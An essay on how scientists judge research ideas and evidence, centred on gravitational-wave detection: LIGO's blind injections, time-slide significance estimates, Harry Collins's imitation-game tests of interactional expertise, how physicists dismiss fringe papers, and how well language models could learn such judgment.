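Exemplars teach a scientist how to attack a problem. She also has to judge which attack is likely to work, and the scientific record has examples of this too, with known outcomes. In *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation*, Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan (2026) collected 11,488 pairs of ideas from public leaderboards in AI research. Models had to predict which idea in each pair had scored higher, using descriptions that left out the results. GPT-5 was right 61% of the time, and a far smaller model trained on the labelled outcomes was right 77% of the time. A version trained partly by trial and reward, which also had to give its reasons, reached 71%, so trial and feedback do not always beat labelled examples.

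Citations can also serve as labels. *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste* (2026) reports that a model trained on them could judge papers from later years and from fields outside its training data. Citations show which ideas other scientists took up, so a model trained on them learns the community's preferences, including any mistaken ones.

Models do less well when they must propose the ideas themselves. For *IdeaTaste*, Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2026) gave six models the literature of four areas of computer science up to the end of 2025 and collected more than 90,000 research proposals from them. The proposals matched papers that people published in 2026 about 18% as often as those papers matched one another. They agreed with the papers on the problem far more often than on the concrete approach.

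Timing explains some of this gap, since the author of a paper from August 2026 could read what came out that spring and the models could not. An unusual idea can also be a good one. But experts who did not know which proposals came from models gave the lowest ratings to those without a human counterpart, which suggests that these were mostly weaker ideas rather than neglected opportunities.

Kanke (2026), in *rTaste*, tested stronger models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, on choosing among their own ideas. The models read seven recent papers about language processing and proposed 415 small experiments in sets of five. They ranked each set before other models ran all the experiments. Model auditors judged 194 of the experiments sound, valuable and new. A model's first choice was the auditors' favourite 38% of the time, against 20% for a random pick. Taking the experiment the model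 had written down first did about as well, so the 38% may not reflect judgment. Models often ranked their ideas in the order they had thought of them, beginning with the obvious ones. Kanke had no human researchers rank the experiments, so we don't know whether people would have chosen better.

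## Blind injections and the standard of proof for gravitational waves

Scientists also have to judge whether their results are real. This was unusually hard for the physicists who had wanted sapphire mirrors for gravitational-wave detectors, because until 2015 nobody had made a detection that the whole field accepted.

Gravitational waves are ripples in space and time that massive objects give off when they accelerate, as two black holes do when they spiral together. A passing wave slightly stretches space in one direction and squeezes it in the perpendicular direction. The Laser Interferometer Gravitational-Wave Observatory (LIGO) has two detectors, one in Hanford, Washington, and one in Livingston, Louisiana. Each uses laser light to compare the lengths of two perpendicular 4 km arms. A detectable wave changes the length of an arm by around a thousandth of the diameter of a proton.

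Faults in the instrument and disturbances from outside can have as large an effect, and physicists call the brief ones glitches. A gravitational wave travels at the speed of light and should reach both sites within 10 milliseconds, so physicists look for matching signals at the two sites. But unrelated glitches sometimes coincide, and much of the argument about proof has concerned how often they do.

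### Joseph Weber and the experimenter's regress

Joseph Weber, of the University of Maryland, built the first gravitational-wave detectors in the 1960s. They were aluminium cylinders weighing more than a tonne, which a strong enough wave should set ringing faintly. In 1969 he reported that cylinders in Maryland and near Chicago had responded together more often than chance would explain. Other groups built detectors and found nothing, and theorists pointed out that waves as strong as Weber's would mean the Galaxy was losing mass implausibly fast. Collins (2011) recalls in *Gravity's Ghost* that by about 1975 no one believed Weber, that he never changed his mind, and that physicists mostly ignored his later papers.

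Collins interviewed the physicists in 1972 and 1975, and later named a difficulty in their dispute the "experimenter's regress". Physicists need a good detector to learn whether strong gravitational waves reach the Earth, but a good detector is one that gives the right result, and the right result depends on whether the waves are there. Weber could therefore say that a detector that found nothing was not as good as his, and his critics could say that his was faulty. The laser builders didn't have this problem because everyone agreed on what a working laser does.

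Collins concluded that experiments alone could not have ended the argument. When he asked physicists why they believed one result over another, their reasons included the experimenter's past failures, the prestige of the university and even nationality.

Weber's critics calibrated their detectors with small electrical pushes of known strength, and found that his way of processing the data picked up the pushes less well than theirs did. Weber replied that real waves might not resemble the pushes. Collins took this to show that calibration settles a dispute only if both sides already agree that the artificial signal is like the real one.

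The physicist and philosopher Allan Franklin answered that the critics still had good reasons for rejecting Weber's claims. One of those reasons seems to me to avoid the regress altogether. Weber had reported an excess of coincidences between his detector and one run by another group in Rochester, New York, but the two groups had recorded the time differently, so he had compared stretches of data about four hours apart. No gravitational wave could have produced that excess, so his method was unreliable whether or not gravitational waves exist.

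### Fake signals and a sealed envelope

LIGO's physicists later found a way to test their judgment against a known answer. In a blind injection, a few trusted members secretly move the detectors' mirrors to imitate a passing wave and seal the details in an envelope, which the collaboration opens when the analysis is finished. The analysts know in advance that there may be no fake signals, one, or several. They can then compare their verdict with the truth, which Weber's contemporaries could never do. Weber's objection to calibration still applies, though, because an injection tests only whether people can recognise the kind of signal the injection team chose to imitate.

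In September 2007 both LIGO detectors registered a small jump at the same moment. Physicists called it the Equinox Event and argued about it for 18 months while Collins watched. It might have been coincidental noise, a distant storm, or a fake. Collins reports that the arguments made some people very angry and badly hurt others. When the collaboration opened the envelope in March 2009, the event turned out to be an injection. The analysts had noticed it but had not been ready to call it a detection, and even then nobody was sure whether they had succeeded or failed. The answer depends on whether a group is more afraid of announcing a false discovery or of missing a real one.

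The envelope also described a second fake, a simulated merger of two stars. The analysis had set this one aside because of an automatic warning about seismic noise at Livingston. In *Search for Gravitational Waves from Compact Binary Coalescence* (2010), the physicists reported that the signal looked nothing like the coincidences that seismic noise had caused. They thought they would probably have overruled the warning and pursued the candidate, but they wrote this after learning that the signal was fake, so we can't be sure.

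### The Big Dog

The next test began on 16 September 2010. Within about a minute of the signal's arrival, the scientists on duty saw a "chirp", the rising tone they expected from two merging stars or black holes. They alerted partner telescopes, which photographed the sky and found nothing. The signal seemed to come from the constellation Canis Major, so they nicknamed it the Big Dog. In Nautilus' *The Cosmologists Who Faked It*, analysts who worked on the signal compare the experience to bidding $100 million for a painting that might be a forgery.

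The signal was strong at both LIGO sites, but a loud glitch had occurred at Livingston nine seconds earlier. *Search for Gravitational Waves from Low Mass Compact Binary Coalescence* (Abadie, Abbott and colleagues, 2011) reports that glitches of this type appeared 10 to 30 times a day, so the chance of one falling in any given nine seconds was 0.1% to 0.3%. The coincidence is less suspicious than these odds suggest, because the analysts might have worried about many other coincidences too, and something unlikely happens near almost any event. They removed the glitch, repeated the analysis and concluded that it was unrelated to the signal.

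Two searches of the same data also gave different results. One compared the data with the predicted shapes of merger signals, and its final estimate was that noise would produce an event like the Big Dog once in 7,000 years. The other looked for any burst of energy common to the detectors. According to slides by Hayama (2011), its estimate was once in 3.27 years, which fell short of its threshold of eight years. The two figures don't contradict each other, because a search for a known shape can dismiss more of the noise, but somebody had to decide to base the claim on the first search.

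The collaborations wrote a paper announcing the discovery and voted unanimously that the work was good enough to publish. On 14 March 2011 they opened the envelope in front of 300 people in California, with another 100 watching by video, and learned that the Big Dog was a blind injection.

The injection was also slightly faulty. The LIGO Scientific Collaboration's account, *“Blind injection” stress-tests LIGO and Virgo’s search for gravitational waves*, explains that the injection team had used old software with an outdated model of the waves and a sign error in the signal for one detector. As a result, the analysts mistook a neutron star and a black hole for two black holes and placed them in the wrong part of the sky. They had noticed that an older model fitted the signal better than the best one available, but couldn't explain why. *Gravitational Waves* (2012), a review by the LIGO physicist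 Keith Riles, counts this among the "mildly nagging worries" that people had when they voted. The worry was justified, but the vote was still right, because the question was whether the detectors had registered a merger signal.

### Counting accidents with time slides

LIGO cannot shield its detectors from gravitational waves, so physicists have no way to record pure noise. They estimate the rate of accidental coincidences with time slides, a method that goes back to Weber. They shift the timestamps of one site's data by much more than 10 milliseconds and look for coincidences again. A single wave can no longer line up with itself, so any match must be accidental. Weber made such a shift by mistake with the Rochester data.

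Physicists repeat the process with many different shifts. If the detectors ran together for a time T, and the shifts are multiples of a step d, there are about T/d possible shifts, each producing another stretch of artificial data of length T. The total is

T_b ≈ T²/d

For the Big Dog, the analysts first tried 100 time shifts and found no chance coincidence as loud, which showed only that the false alarm rate was below one in 23 years. They then applied every possible shift in steps of five seconds to four months of data, producing the equivalent of 200,000 years of data.

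To turn a rate into a probability, suppose that false alarms at least as loud as the candidate arrive at random at an average rate R. Over an observing time T, physicists should expect RT of them. The chance of getting none is exp(−RT), so the chance of at least one is

p = 1 − exp(−RT)

When RT is small, p is almost equal to RT. Physicists often convert p into sigmas, the number of standard deviations from the centre of a bell curve beyond which the tail has probability p.

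### The little dogs

In the 200,000 years of shifted data, the analysts found five chance coincidences at least as loud as the Big Dog. All five paired the Big Dog's own signal at Hanford with an unrelated glitch at Livingston. These became known as little dogs, and physicists disagreed about whether to count them.

The argument for counting them is that a significance test estimates how often noise alone would produce something this loud. If there was only noise, the event at Hanford was noise too, and a detector that has made one such noise may make another. Throwing the event out assumes that the signal was a real wave, which the test should help to decide. The argument against counting them is that a real wave is not part of the noise, so a strong signal would lower its own significance. Each side needed to know whether the signal was real before it could say how much noise there was,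 so the dispute was a small version of the experimenter's regress.

The table shows the consequences. Abadie and colleagues multiplied the rate by six because they had searched six categories of event, any of which might have produced a false alarm. I applied the same factor to the second row and used their observing time of 0.47 years throughout. The third row uses Riles's rough extrapolation, which he stresses is not established.

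| Treatment of the little dogs | Louder accidents in 200,000 years | False alarm rate | p | Sigma |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counted | 5 | 1 in 7,000 years | 7 × 10⁻⁵ | 3.8 |
| Left out, limit from the data | 0 | below 1 in 33,000 years | below 1.4 × 10⁻⁵ | above 4.2 |
| Left out, extrapolated | none | about 1 in 700,000 years | 7 × 10⁻⁷ | 4.8 |

The five little dogs are also weaker evidence about the noise than they appear, because all of them include the same Hanford event. *Systematic errors in estimation of gravitational-wave candidate significance* (Capano, Dent and colleagues, 2016) shows that the uncertainty in the noise estimate depends on the number of loud events in the single detectors, not on the number of pairs that the slides make from them. With only one loud event, the uncertainty is about as large as the estimate itself.

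Capano and colleagues also tested the two choices on 14 simulated experiments with different kinds of noise and different numbers of real signals, generating 100,000 observing runs for each. The people estimating the false alarm probabilities did not know the true ones. Both choices gave about the same answer except for the rarest events. For those, counting everything usually gave a median estimate that matched the truth, while leaving coincidences out gave the right average over many runs. An average can be right when most of the estimates are too small and a few are much too large. Physicists announcing a first detection have only one run and would rather understate its significance than exaggerate it, so the recommendation to count everything seems sensible to me. But it depends on a judgment about which error is worse, and the simulations could not settle that.

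### The 2015 detection

On 14 September 2015 both LIGO sites registered a signal seven milliseconds apart. The collaborations announced it five months later in *Observation of Gravitational Waves from a Binary Black Hole Merger* (2016). The signal came from two black holes of about 36 and 29 times the mass of the Sun.

They counted the candidate in its own background. Even so, the signal was louder than every accident in the equivalent of 608,000 years. That figure follows from the formula for time slides. They had 16 days of data, or 1.38 million seconds, and with steps of a tenth of a second T²/d comes to about 606,000 years. They had searched three classes of event, so the most they could say was that the false alarm rate was less than one in 608,000/3, or about 203,000 years. Sixteen days is 0.0438 years, so

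p < 1 − exp(−0.0438/203,000) ≈ 2 × 10⁻⁷

which is 5.1 sigma.

This number says less about the signal than it seems to. Since the signal was louder than all the accidents, R was simply three divided by T_b, and p was therefore about

3/T_b × T ≈ 3d/T

The signal's loudness does not appear in the formula above, so a signal twice as loud would have had the same 5.1 sigma. The significance depended on how long the detectors had been running. The LIGO Scientific Collaboration and Virgo Collaboration's internal report *GW150914 Detection Case* (October 2015) used only 5.7 days of data and could put p no lower than 1.33 × 10⁻⁶, or about 4.7 sigma. By the same formula, about 12 days would have been enough to pass five sigma. After the collaborations had tripled the original 16 days of data, *Binary Black Hole Mergers in the first Advanced LIGO Observing Run* (2016) revised the event's significance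 to 5.3 sigma.

The burst search also found the signal, at a significance of 4.6 sigma. This fell to 4.4 sigma when the analysts merged two of their classes and so assumed less about the signal's shape.

Time slides also assume that noise at one site is independent of noise at the other. A lightning storm or power surge that affected both sites would break this assumption, and no number of shifts would reveal it. The collaborations separately checked for such disturbances with seismometers, microphones, magnetometers and radio receivers at each site, and found that they could account for at most 6% of the signal's amplitude. The 5.1 sigma significance therefore depends on these checks, which have no significance figure of their own.

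### "Evidence for" and "observation of"

The collaborations had titled the Big Dog paper "Evidence for the Direct Detection of Gravitational Waves from a Black Hole Binary Coalescence". The title of the 2016 paper begins with "Observation". Particle physicists customarily call a result evidence from three sigma and an observation or discovery from five. By that custom, the Big Dog was evidence whichever way the little dogs were treated, and the 2015 event just qualified as an observation. But the custom doesn't specify which search to quote, and if the collaborations had relied on the burst search alone, the customary word for the 2015 event would have been "evidence".

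Collins had studied such choices in the 1990s, when groups in Italy and Louisiana were running improved versions of Weber's cylinders. The Italians were willing to publish suggestive coincidences so that other physicists could judge them. The Louisiana group thought that a laboratory should be sure of its results before publishing. Collins described these as different evidential cultures, and distinguished three things on which they can differ:

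- Who is responsible for deciding whether a result is right. It may be the laboratory, before it publishes, or the whole scientific community afterwards.
- How much a claim interprets the data. "Two detectors responded together" is a more modest claim than "we have detected gravitational waves".
- How much risk of a statistical accident is acceptable.

A group can be cautious about one aspect of a claim and bold about another. The Big Dog paper's title rested on weaker statistical evidence than particle physicists require for a discovery, but it made a very specific claim about black holes, which proved wrong. Weber's 1969 paper also had "evidence for" in its title, so the phrase alone doesn't show how careful a group has been.

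LIGO and Virgo mostly kept to the Louisiana view, arguing in private until hundreds of people agreed. They were more open about a second candidate, from October 2015. After they removed the first signal from the background, noise as loud as the candidate was expected once every 2.3 years, which gave a p-value of 0.02. In *GW150914* (2016), they declined to claim it as a signal but published its significance and the masses the black holes would have if it were real. Three years later, with better methods, they reclassified it as a detection.

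### What a model could learn from the record

Much of what the physicists argued about has since been written into public rules. The table sorts some of their decisions by how fully they have been turned into such rules.

| Question | How physicists settled it | What is in print |
|---|---|---|
| How close in time must two signals be? | Within 15 milliseconds, allowing for errors in timing | A rule |
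| Does a candidate count in its own background? | Yes, but remove it when judging weaker ones | A rule |
| May analysts adjust their software after seeing a candidate? | No | A rule |
| Did somebody plant the 2015 signal? | No, after checks on the equipment | Reasons |
| Does a seismic warning rule out a candidate? | Probably not, if the signal looks unlike seismic noise | Reasons, written afterwards |
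| Which search should carry the claim? | Discussion | The outcome |
| How much checking is enough? | Discussion and a vote | The outcome |

A text-trained model should have little trouble with the rules. The rule about the little dogs appears with its justification in *1-OGC* (2018), a catalogue of mergers, and physicists still use a version of it. *MADGRAV* (2026), a search of LIGO data, excluded only the candidate's own pairing from its background. In 2010 a physicist had to be in the room to know that the question existed, but a model can now read the answer, the reason for it and the simulations, and can do the calculation.

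The reasons are harder to learn from, because the documents contain more conclusions than examples. The *Detection Case* refers to a checklist of at least 92 items, which the physicists had partly practised on injections. *Detection Confidence Tests for Burst and Inspiral Candidate Events* (2008) contains an earlier version. The physicists looked for aircraft, wind and cosmic rays, and ruled out a prank partly because nobody at that time had the technical means to make a convincing blind injection. They also listened to the data as sound and heard nothing suspicious. A model can learn from this that listening is worthwhile, but to learn what a suspicious recording sounds like it would need labelled recordings, as a program for reading mammograms needs labelled images. The *Detection Case* is public, but the spreadsheet in which the physicists worked through the checklist was open only to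 members.

That report also ended with a judgment that did not follow from the checklist. Several checks were unfinished, including the survey of electromagnetic disturbances that might have affected both sites, but the report's writers thought the case strong enough to move to the next step of the detection procedure. They gave their evidence, but no rule for deciding how many checks could be left unfinished.

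The physicists let Collins follow their private arguments, and he has published many of them, so a model can read what each side said. But it has very few cases to learn from. Before 2015 the collaborations had argued at length over only a handful of candidates, and the two best documented were fakes. Since then they have published hundreds of detections with their false alarm rates, and a model could learn from those how physicists treat an ordinary merger. These detections are less useful for judging a kind of signal that nobody has seen before, such as a burst from an exploding star, where the shape is uncertain and Weber's objection to calibration is strongest.

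Blind injections would be a good way to test how well a model judges such cases. They would have to be new, because the answers to the two earlier ones have been published. Physicists could add simulated signals, some of them unusual, to some stretches of recorded noise and leave other stretches unchanged, then give a model the data, the instrument logs and the checklist. They would ask it whether to announce a detection, publish a cautious report or keep checking, and compare its answer with what they had planted. With a few hundred trials, they could measure how often the model announced noise as a detection and how often it missed a signal. Two injections were too few to measure those rates for the collaborations.

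## The sociologist who passed as a gravitational-wave physicist

The sociologist Harry Collins tested whether gravitational-wave physicists could tell him apart from one of their own. He had followed their field since the dispute over Joseph Weber's detectors, and from the mid-1990s he spent more time with them than with other sociologists. He could not do their calculations, contribute to their papers or help build a detector. But he could discuss the physics with them over lunch, and he wanted to know how far that ability went.

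### Seven questions by email

Collins (2016), in *An 'Imitation Game' concerning gravitational wave physics*, describes the test, which Nature reported in 2006. A gravitational-wave physicist emailed seven questions to Collins and to another physicist in the field. Nine more physicists then read both sets of answers, without names, and had to say which came from the real physicist and which from Collins. Seven said they could not tell, and the other two chose Collins. (Some accounts from the time, including a blog post by the physicist Chad Orzel, have seven of the nine choosing Collins.)

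Slides from the Cardiff School of Social Sciences, where Collins worked, reproduce four of the questions with both answers, paraphrased here.

| Question | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|
| Is a spherical detector equally sensitive to waves from all over the sky? | Yes, unlike a cylinder, which responds best to waves arriving at right angles to its long axis | Yes |
| Do a bar detector and an interferometer's mirrors keep moving after a burst has passed? | The bar does, the mirrors don't | The bar does, but the distance between the mirrors follows the wave as it passes |
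| Could an interferometer detect a wave that makes a ring of particles swell and shrink but stay round? | Yes, if you add the changes in the two arms instead of subtracting them | It depends on the direction of the source |
| If the mirrors were electrically charged, could a radio wave have the same effect as a gravitational wave? | You could detect it, but it would typically change one arm and not both | No, it could only mimic the effect |

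The slides label the answers only as A and B. In an online discussion, *Faking It*, someone who had heard Collins speak about the test recalled the physicist's answer to the ring question. It matches A, so B is probably Collins's.

His answer to the ring question is a good one. A wave of this kind, which physicists call a breathing wave, stretches space equally in every direction at right angles to its path and not at all along its path. If the path makes an angle α with one arm and β with the other, the arms stretch in proportion to sin²α and sin²β. The interferometer measures the difference:

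signal ∝ sin²α − sin²β

A wave from directly overhead meets both arms at 90°, so the signal is zero. The signal is greatest when the wave travels along one arm, because only the other arm stretches. Answer B correctly gives the direction of the greatest signal and says there is none from anywhere on the plane that bisects the angle between the arms. It misses only a second plane of zero signal, at right angles to the first. Collins told an interviewer, in Scientific American's *Scientists Know Better Than You*, that some of the questions were new to him and that he had to work out the answers.

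The test may have been easier for Collins than an ordinary conversation among physicists. According to Collins and Evans (2015), in *Expertise Revisited I*, it excluded mathematical questions and personal ones, such as who supervised your doctorate, and some editing removed obvious signs of style. Orzel (2006), in *An Enthusiastic Amateur is Worse Than Any Pro*, was not surprised by the result, since good science writers without science degrees also explain physics well in words. He reports that the judges disliked the real physicist's jargon, which they took as an attempt to impress. Collins may therefore have benefited from writing more plainly.

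The panel of nine judges was also small. If each had a 28% chance of spotting the physicist, all nine would fail about 5% of the time, since 0.72⁹ is about 0.05. All nine read the same pair of answers, and another physicist might have been easier to pick out.

### The repeat in 2015

After the Big Dog, Collins went to about one meeting a year. To find out how much he had forgotten, he asked the Cardiff physicist Sathyaprakash for eight new questions. One was whether analysts could separate two identical neutron-star mergers a second apart, and another was how ten times more laser power would change a detector's sensitivity at different frequencies.

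Nine people answered: Collins, three gravitational-wave physicists, three astronomers or astrophysicists from the same department, and two social scientists who knew his work. Markers then scored the 72 answers in random order, from 1 ("does not know" the physics) to 4 ("knows" it). Totals could range from 8 to 32.

| Who answered | Marked by 4 gravitational-wave physicists | Marked by 2 social scientists who knew his work | Marked by 2 other social scientists | Marked by Collins |
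|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gravitational-wave physicists | 27 | 27 | 19 | 23 |
| Other physicists | 19 | 23 | 17 | 13 |
| Social scientists | 17 | 20 | 19 | 11 |
| Collins | 25 | 27 | 20 | 28 |

The specialists scored Collins two points below their colleagues and six above the other physicists. He gives only group averages, so one of the three specialists may have scored lower than he did. The social scientists with no connection to the work gave everyone about the same mark, so a panel of laypeople could not tell whether a fluent answer is an expert one.

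The other physicists' scores are the most relevant to text-trained models. The highest scorer among them told Collins that he had relied on seminars, papers he had read for review committees, and semi-popular articles, so he had learned about gravitational waves mostly from formal talks and print. He also had the mathematics and general physics that Collins lacked. But he had read only a little of the literature, whereas a model may have read most of it, so his score is weak evidence of how much someone could learn from reading alone.

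Collins marked the physicists down partly because his knowledge was out of date. One question asked why a planned detector would be underground. Masses moving nearby pull on the mirrors by gravity, and Collins thought the main source of this disturbance was air, whose density changes with the wind. That had been the accepted view a decade earlier, but physicists had since decided that tiny ripples in the ground matter much more, and a detector has to be deeper to avoid those. Collins thought the physicists had all got it wrong until he made inquiries.

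Collins takes this as an example of how expertise fades without constant conversation. But the change was also in print. He quotes a review article from 2000 that mentions the weather and one from 2011 that gives seismic waves as the cause. A model trained on the 2011 article could have answered correctly in 2015, when Collins, after four decades of contact with the field, did not.

### Understanding a practice through talk

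Collins had what he calls interactional expertise, which is mastery of a specialty's language, gained by talking with its practitioners, without the ability to do the work. Contributory expertise is the ability to do it. He and his Cardiff colleague Robert Evans argue that science depends on interactional expertise because referees and managers of large projects constantly judge work they could not do themselves.

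An argument Collins had in 2000 with Barry Barish, then director of LIGO, shows what the skill involves. Barish held that unknown noise was not much of a threat to LIGO. A prototype with 40-metre arms had already measured movements almost as small as LIGO needed to detect, and arms a hundred times longer would supply most of the remaining sensitivity. Collins asked whether the prototype had used power recycling, which LIGO would need to build up more light in its arms. It had not, and Barish agreed that the new arrangement could bring new noise, though he called this a technical matter, not a fundamental one. Collins had found the weak point in the argument without doing a calculation, but he was also drawing on what a dissatisfied LIGO scientist and a former director had told him.

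Collins and Evans go further with their strong interactional hypothesis, which holds that someone who has only talked with practitioners can, in principle, become indistinguishable from a practitioner in any test that involves language alone. They call this a bold conjecture that may be wrong. The hypothesis rests on a distinction between a community and its members. A language of tennis could not exist unless some people played tennis, but a person who doesn't play can learn that language, and with it an understanding of the game, from players.

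They have tested this with people who lack an ability that those around them have. In these games a judge questions two people, one of whom is pretending to belong to the judge's group. The researchers subtract wrong identifications from right ones and divide by the total, so 1 means judges always spot the pretender and 0 means they do no better than chance. The ratio was 0.13 when blind people pretended to be sighted and 0.86 when sighted people pretended to be blind. Blind people grow up hearing sighted people talk, but few sighted people spend much time listening to blind people. For the 2006 test with Collins, the same formula gives (0 − 2)/9, or −0.22.

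The sighted were so bad at pretending that it is evidently not easy in itself. In *Experiments with interactional expertise*, Collins, Evans and colleagues (2006) draw the same conclusion from their early experiments, in which people who knew a group's talk well passed and others did not.

### Whether an expert needs a body

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus had argued since the 1960s that computers could not be intelligent without bodies, because people understand the world by moving about in it. The AI researcher Douglas Lenat answered with the case of Madeleine, a woman whom the neurologist Oliver Sacks had described. She was blind and severely disabled from birth, but she had learned through conversation and spoke fluently.

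Dreyfus and the philosopher Evan Selinger replied that Madeleine still had a body, with a front and a back, and could extend what she knew from it to things she had never done. Selinger and Mix (2004), in *On interactional expertise*, also accused Collins of misunderstanding embodiment. Collins answered that, if they are right, a person needs very little body to learn a great deal.

Ribeiro, a former student of Collins who later worked with Dreyfus, and a colleague, Lima, pressed the point by arguing that people who watch or take part in a practice understand it better than people who only hear about it. They added that Madeleine had a full social life, in which others fed her, carried her about and were kind or unkind to her. In *A thousand words is worth a picture*, Collins and Evans (2016) are willing to accept this description. But they point out that Madeleine could discuss other people's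 lives as well as her own needs, and ask where that understanding came from if not from conversation. If she could extend her experience that far, they see no reason she couldn't learn gravitational-wave physics from physicists.

This reply counts against the claim that people must do a thing to understand it, but less against the weaker claim that they must have done something. Collins and Evans admit that Sacks is not a reliable source on this question, because he was writing for another purpose. Collins's own case can't settle it either, because he had walked around the detectors and had a lifetime of ordinary experience with things that swing, ring and shake. A language model with no body would be a purer test than any person.

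Collins agreed with Lenat that a mind could learn a language without a human-like body. His objection to computers was that nobody could socialise them. If he is right, a model's lack of a body matters less than how it learned its language.

### Talk and print

Collins learned by talking to people who could correct him, and he could choose whom to ask. A model in training cannot ask the writers of its texts what they meant. In Collins and Evans's classification of expertise, knowledge gained from research papers is "primary source knowledge", a step below interactional expertise. They would presumably place a text-trained model at that level.

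Even written messages were easier for Collins to understand when he knew the writers. He kept 104 emails by 45 people from the first two days of discussion about the 2015 signal. He roughly knew 20 of those people, and a few years earlier he would have known about 40. When he told a physicist that he had found one argument very weird, the physicist replied that it was perhaps less weird considering who had made it. When Collins didn't know the person, he could follow the words but not judge how seriously to take them.

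The comparison also favours models in one respect, because they now do well on mathematical questions, which the organisers kept out of the 2006 test to give Collins a fair chance. Collins could talk like a physicist but could not do the calculations, which a model may be able to do without having taken part in physicists' conversations. Physics World's *Spot the physicist*, a review of a book by Collins and Evans, argues that being able to calculate matters more than talking like a physicist. Its reviewer would rather have a physicist from another field referee a gravitational-wave paper than a sociologist who could pass the test. The 2015 scores don't refute this, because answering questions in words is a different task from refereeing.

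### A breathing wave and an impossible neutron star

Collins, Grote and colleagues (2026) asked panels of language models two insider questions of this kind in *Large language models eroding science understanding*, a paper mainly about models they had supplied with fringe papers. The first question, much like the ring question from 2006, was whether interferometers could detect a breathing wave.

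The answers were bland, and most described how detectors like LIGO work. Some included the claim that the wave would be undetectable, which is true only for certain directions. Others included suggestions that conflicted with what everyone around a detector knows, which is that nobody can turn an interferometer with 4 km arms to face a source or know beforehand when a wave will come or from where.

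The second prompt was to write up a supposed LIGO detection for a physics journal. In this scenario, a black hole of 1,000 solar masses had merged with a neutron star of 10, and astronomers were searching for the expected flash of light and other radiation. One or two of the models' responses mentioned that a neutron star cannot exceed about 2.5 solar masses, but none mentioned that LIGO could not have made the detection.

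An insider would see this from the mass. As two objects spiral together, the wave's frequency rises until their orbit becomes unstable, which for a total mass of M Suns happens at about

f ≈ 4,400/M hertz

For the 2015 black holes, which had a combined mass of 65 solar masses, this gives 68 hertz, well within LIGO's range. For 1,010 solar masses it gives 4.4 hertz, and ground vibrations swamp LIGO's measurements below roughly 10 hertz. The final plunge reaches higher frequencies, but only about 12 hertz unless the merged black hole is spinning fast. LIGO's physicists also find the masses by comparing a signal with a bank of calculated signals, and the bank contains none for masses this large.

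Collins and colleagues do not say which models they tested, how many there were or when they ran the test, and they do not print the answers. Their work with the fringe papers used ChatGPT 5.1 in November 2025, so the panels may date from about the same time, and the results may not hold for stronger models released since. They also report no physicists' answers to either prompt. They concede that writing such questions took some expertise and that the models' failure is perhaps not so surprising.

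The second prompt also asked for a paper, not an opinion. A model could have known the limit on neutron stars and still written the paper, just as the models in the apocalypse puzzle answered the usual question about the car. Asking the same models afterwards whether anything in the announcement was impossible would have shown whether they didn't know the limit or were only following the request.

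The announcement has another fault, which Collins and colleagues do not mention. A black hole produces a flash only if its tides tear the neutron star apart before swallowing it. For a star of radius R and mass m, that happens at a distance of about

d ≈ R × (M/m)^(1/3)

where M is now the mass of the black hole. An ordinary neutron star has a radius of about 12 km and a mass of 1.4 Suns, so a black hole of 1,000 solar masses would tear it apart at roughly 107 km from its centre. But the edge of such a black hole is nearly 3,000 km from the centre, or half that if it spins as fast as possible. The star would go in whole, and astronomers would have no reason to expect a flash. This calculation, like the ones for the frequency and the breathing wave, uses only published physics, so a model that missed these points need not have been short of anything that physicists say only to one another.

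## How physicists recognise a fringe paper

Physicists also have to decide which papers to read, and they seldom explain those decisions in print. Late in 2010 Harry Collins received a newly published paper from a physicist at an established university, whom he calls "John Clapham". Clapham argued that LIGO could never detect a gravitational wave, because a wave would affect light only in a dielectric, an insulating material such as glass or air, and the light in LIGO's arms travels through a vacuum. If Clapham was right, physicists were spending about a billion dollars on detectors that could not work.

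Collins emailed the paper to a dozen gravitational-wave scientists and asked what they would normally do with it. Of the ten who replied, none intended to study it further, and only two would ask anyone else about it. Two had heard of the journal, one had heard of the author, and nobody had heard of the paper. Collins reports these answers in his working paper *Rejecting Knowledge Claims*, published in a journal as *Rejecting knowledge claims inside and outside science* (2014).

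The paper looked professional, with equations and clear figures, and a physicist in the field told Collins, "This man knows how to write a scientific paper." Only one of the ten, a senior theorist, said he could dismiss it on purely technical grounds. He had once calculated how these detectors respond to a wave, and his result disagreed with Clapham's. Collins points out that the calculation used premises Clapham was challenging.

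Lack of time explains much of the reaction. One scientist had a folder of about 800 unread papers, many of them very good. Reading them at an hour each would take him twenty working weeks, so he would not add a paper that looked wrong.

### Eight reasons and where to find them

Collins used the replies and his own knowledge of the field to list eight reasons for ignoring the paper. The right-hand column below gives an assessment of whether someone with only texts and publication records could find each reason.

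| Reason for ignoring the paper | Could text or records reveal it? |
|---|---|
| 1. Training directs physicists to some literature and away from the rest | Partly. Records show what specialists cite, but not what they skip |
| 2. The style is wrong in ways that are hard to state | Largely, from patterns of wording |
| 3. They have never heard of the journal | Yes, from how often the field cites it |
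| 4. They have never heard of the author | Yes, in the same way |
| 5. They have never met this paper or similar ones by the author | Yes, in the same way |
| 6. The author has achieved little | Partly. Publications are public, but the standard for "little" is not |
| 7. The journal and the paper mostly cite a small circle | Yes, from reference lists, though they don't say how much is too much |
| 8. It is a typical anti-relativity paper, and such papers are past their sell-by date | Partly. Textbooks contain the evidence for relativity, but the loss of interest shows mainly as silence |

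Collins is more pessimistic. He had never heard of the journal or the author either, but he could not use this because he did not know which ones a physicist should have heard of. Even reason 7 is hard to turn into a rule, since Collins cited himself about as often as Clapham did, according to one of the ten physicists.

A program with a citation database has an advantage over Collins because it can count how often LIGO's physicists cite each journal and work out from that what they would be expected to know. Collins and Thorne object that physicists would not accept such a statistical measure because it would rule out every new idea from the start. But physicists who dismiss a paper because they have never heard of its author rule out unknown innovators just as firmly.

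Several replies also contained ordinary physics. Some physicists said that Clapham ignored experiments showing that light travels at the same speed in every direction, and others said that the effects he described would have turned up in many other experiments. Collins files these remarks under reason 8, but a text-trained model could have learned to make them from textbooks. In 2015 LIGO detected a gravitational wave using light travelling through a vacuum.

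### What the arXiv filters caught

Of the signs that mark a fringe paper, style sounds the hardest to learn from text, but a computer has learned a good deal of it. Physicists post most of their papers on the arXiv server before journals publish them. When the sociologist Luis Reyes-Galindo studied arXiv, it received about 100,000 submissions a year and had the equivalent of fewer than six full-time staff. Software flagged doubtful papers, and volunteer moderators checked them.

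Reyes-Galindo (2016), in *Automating the Horae*, describes two filters. The first looks at technical words and was meant only to sort papers by subject. For each subject c, it scores a paper by how often other papers in that subject use its words w:

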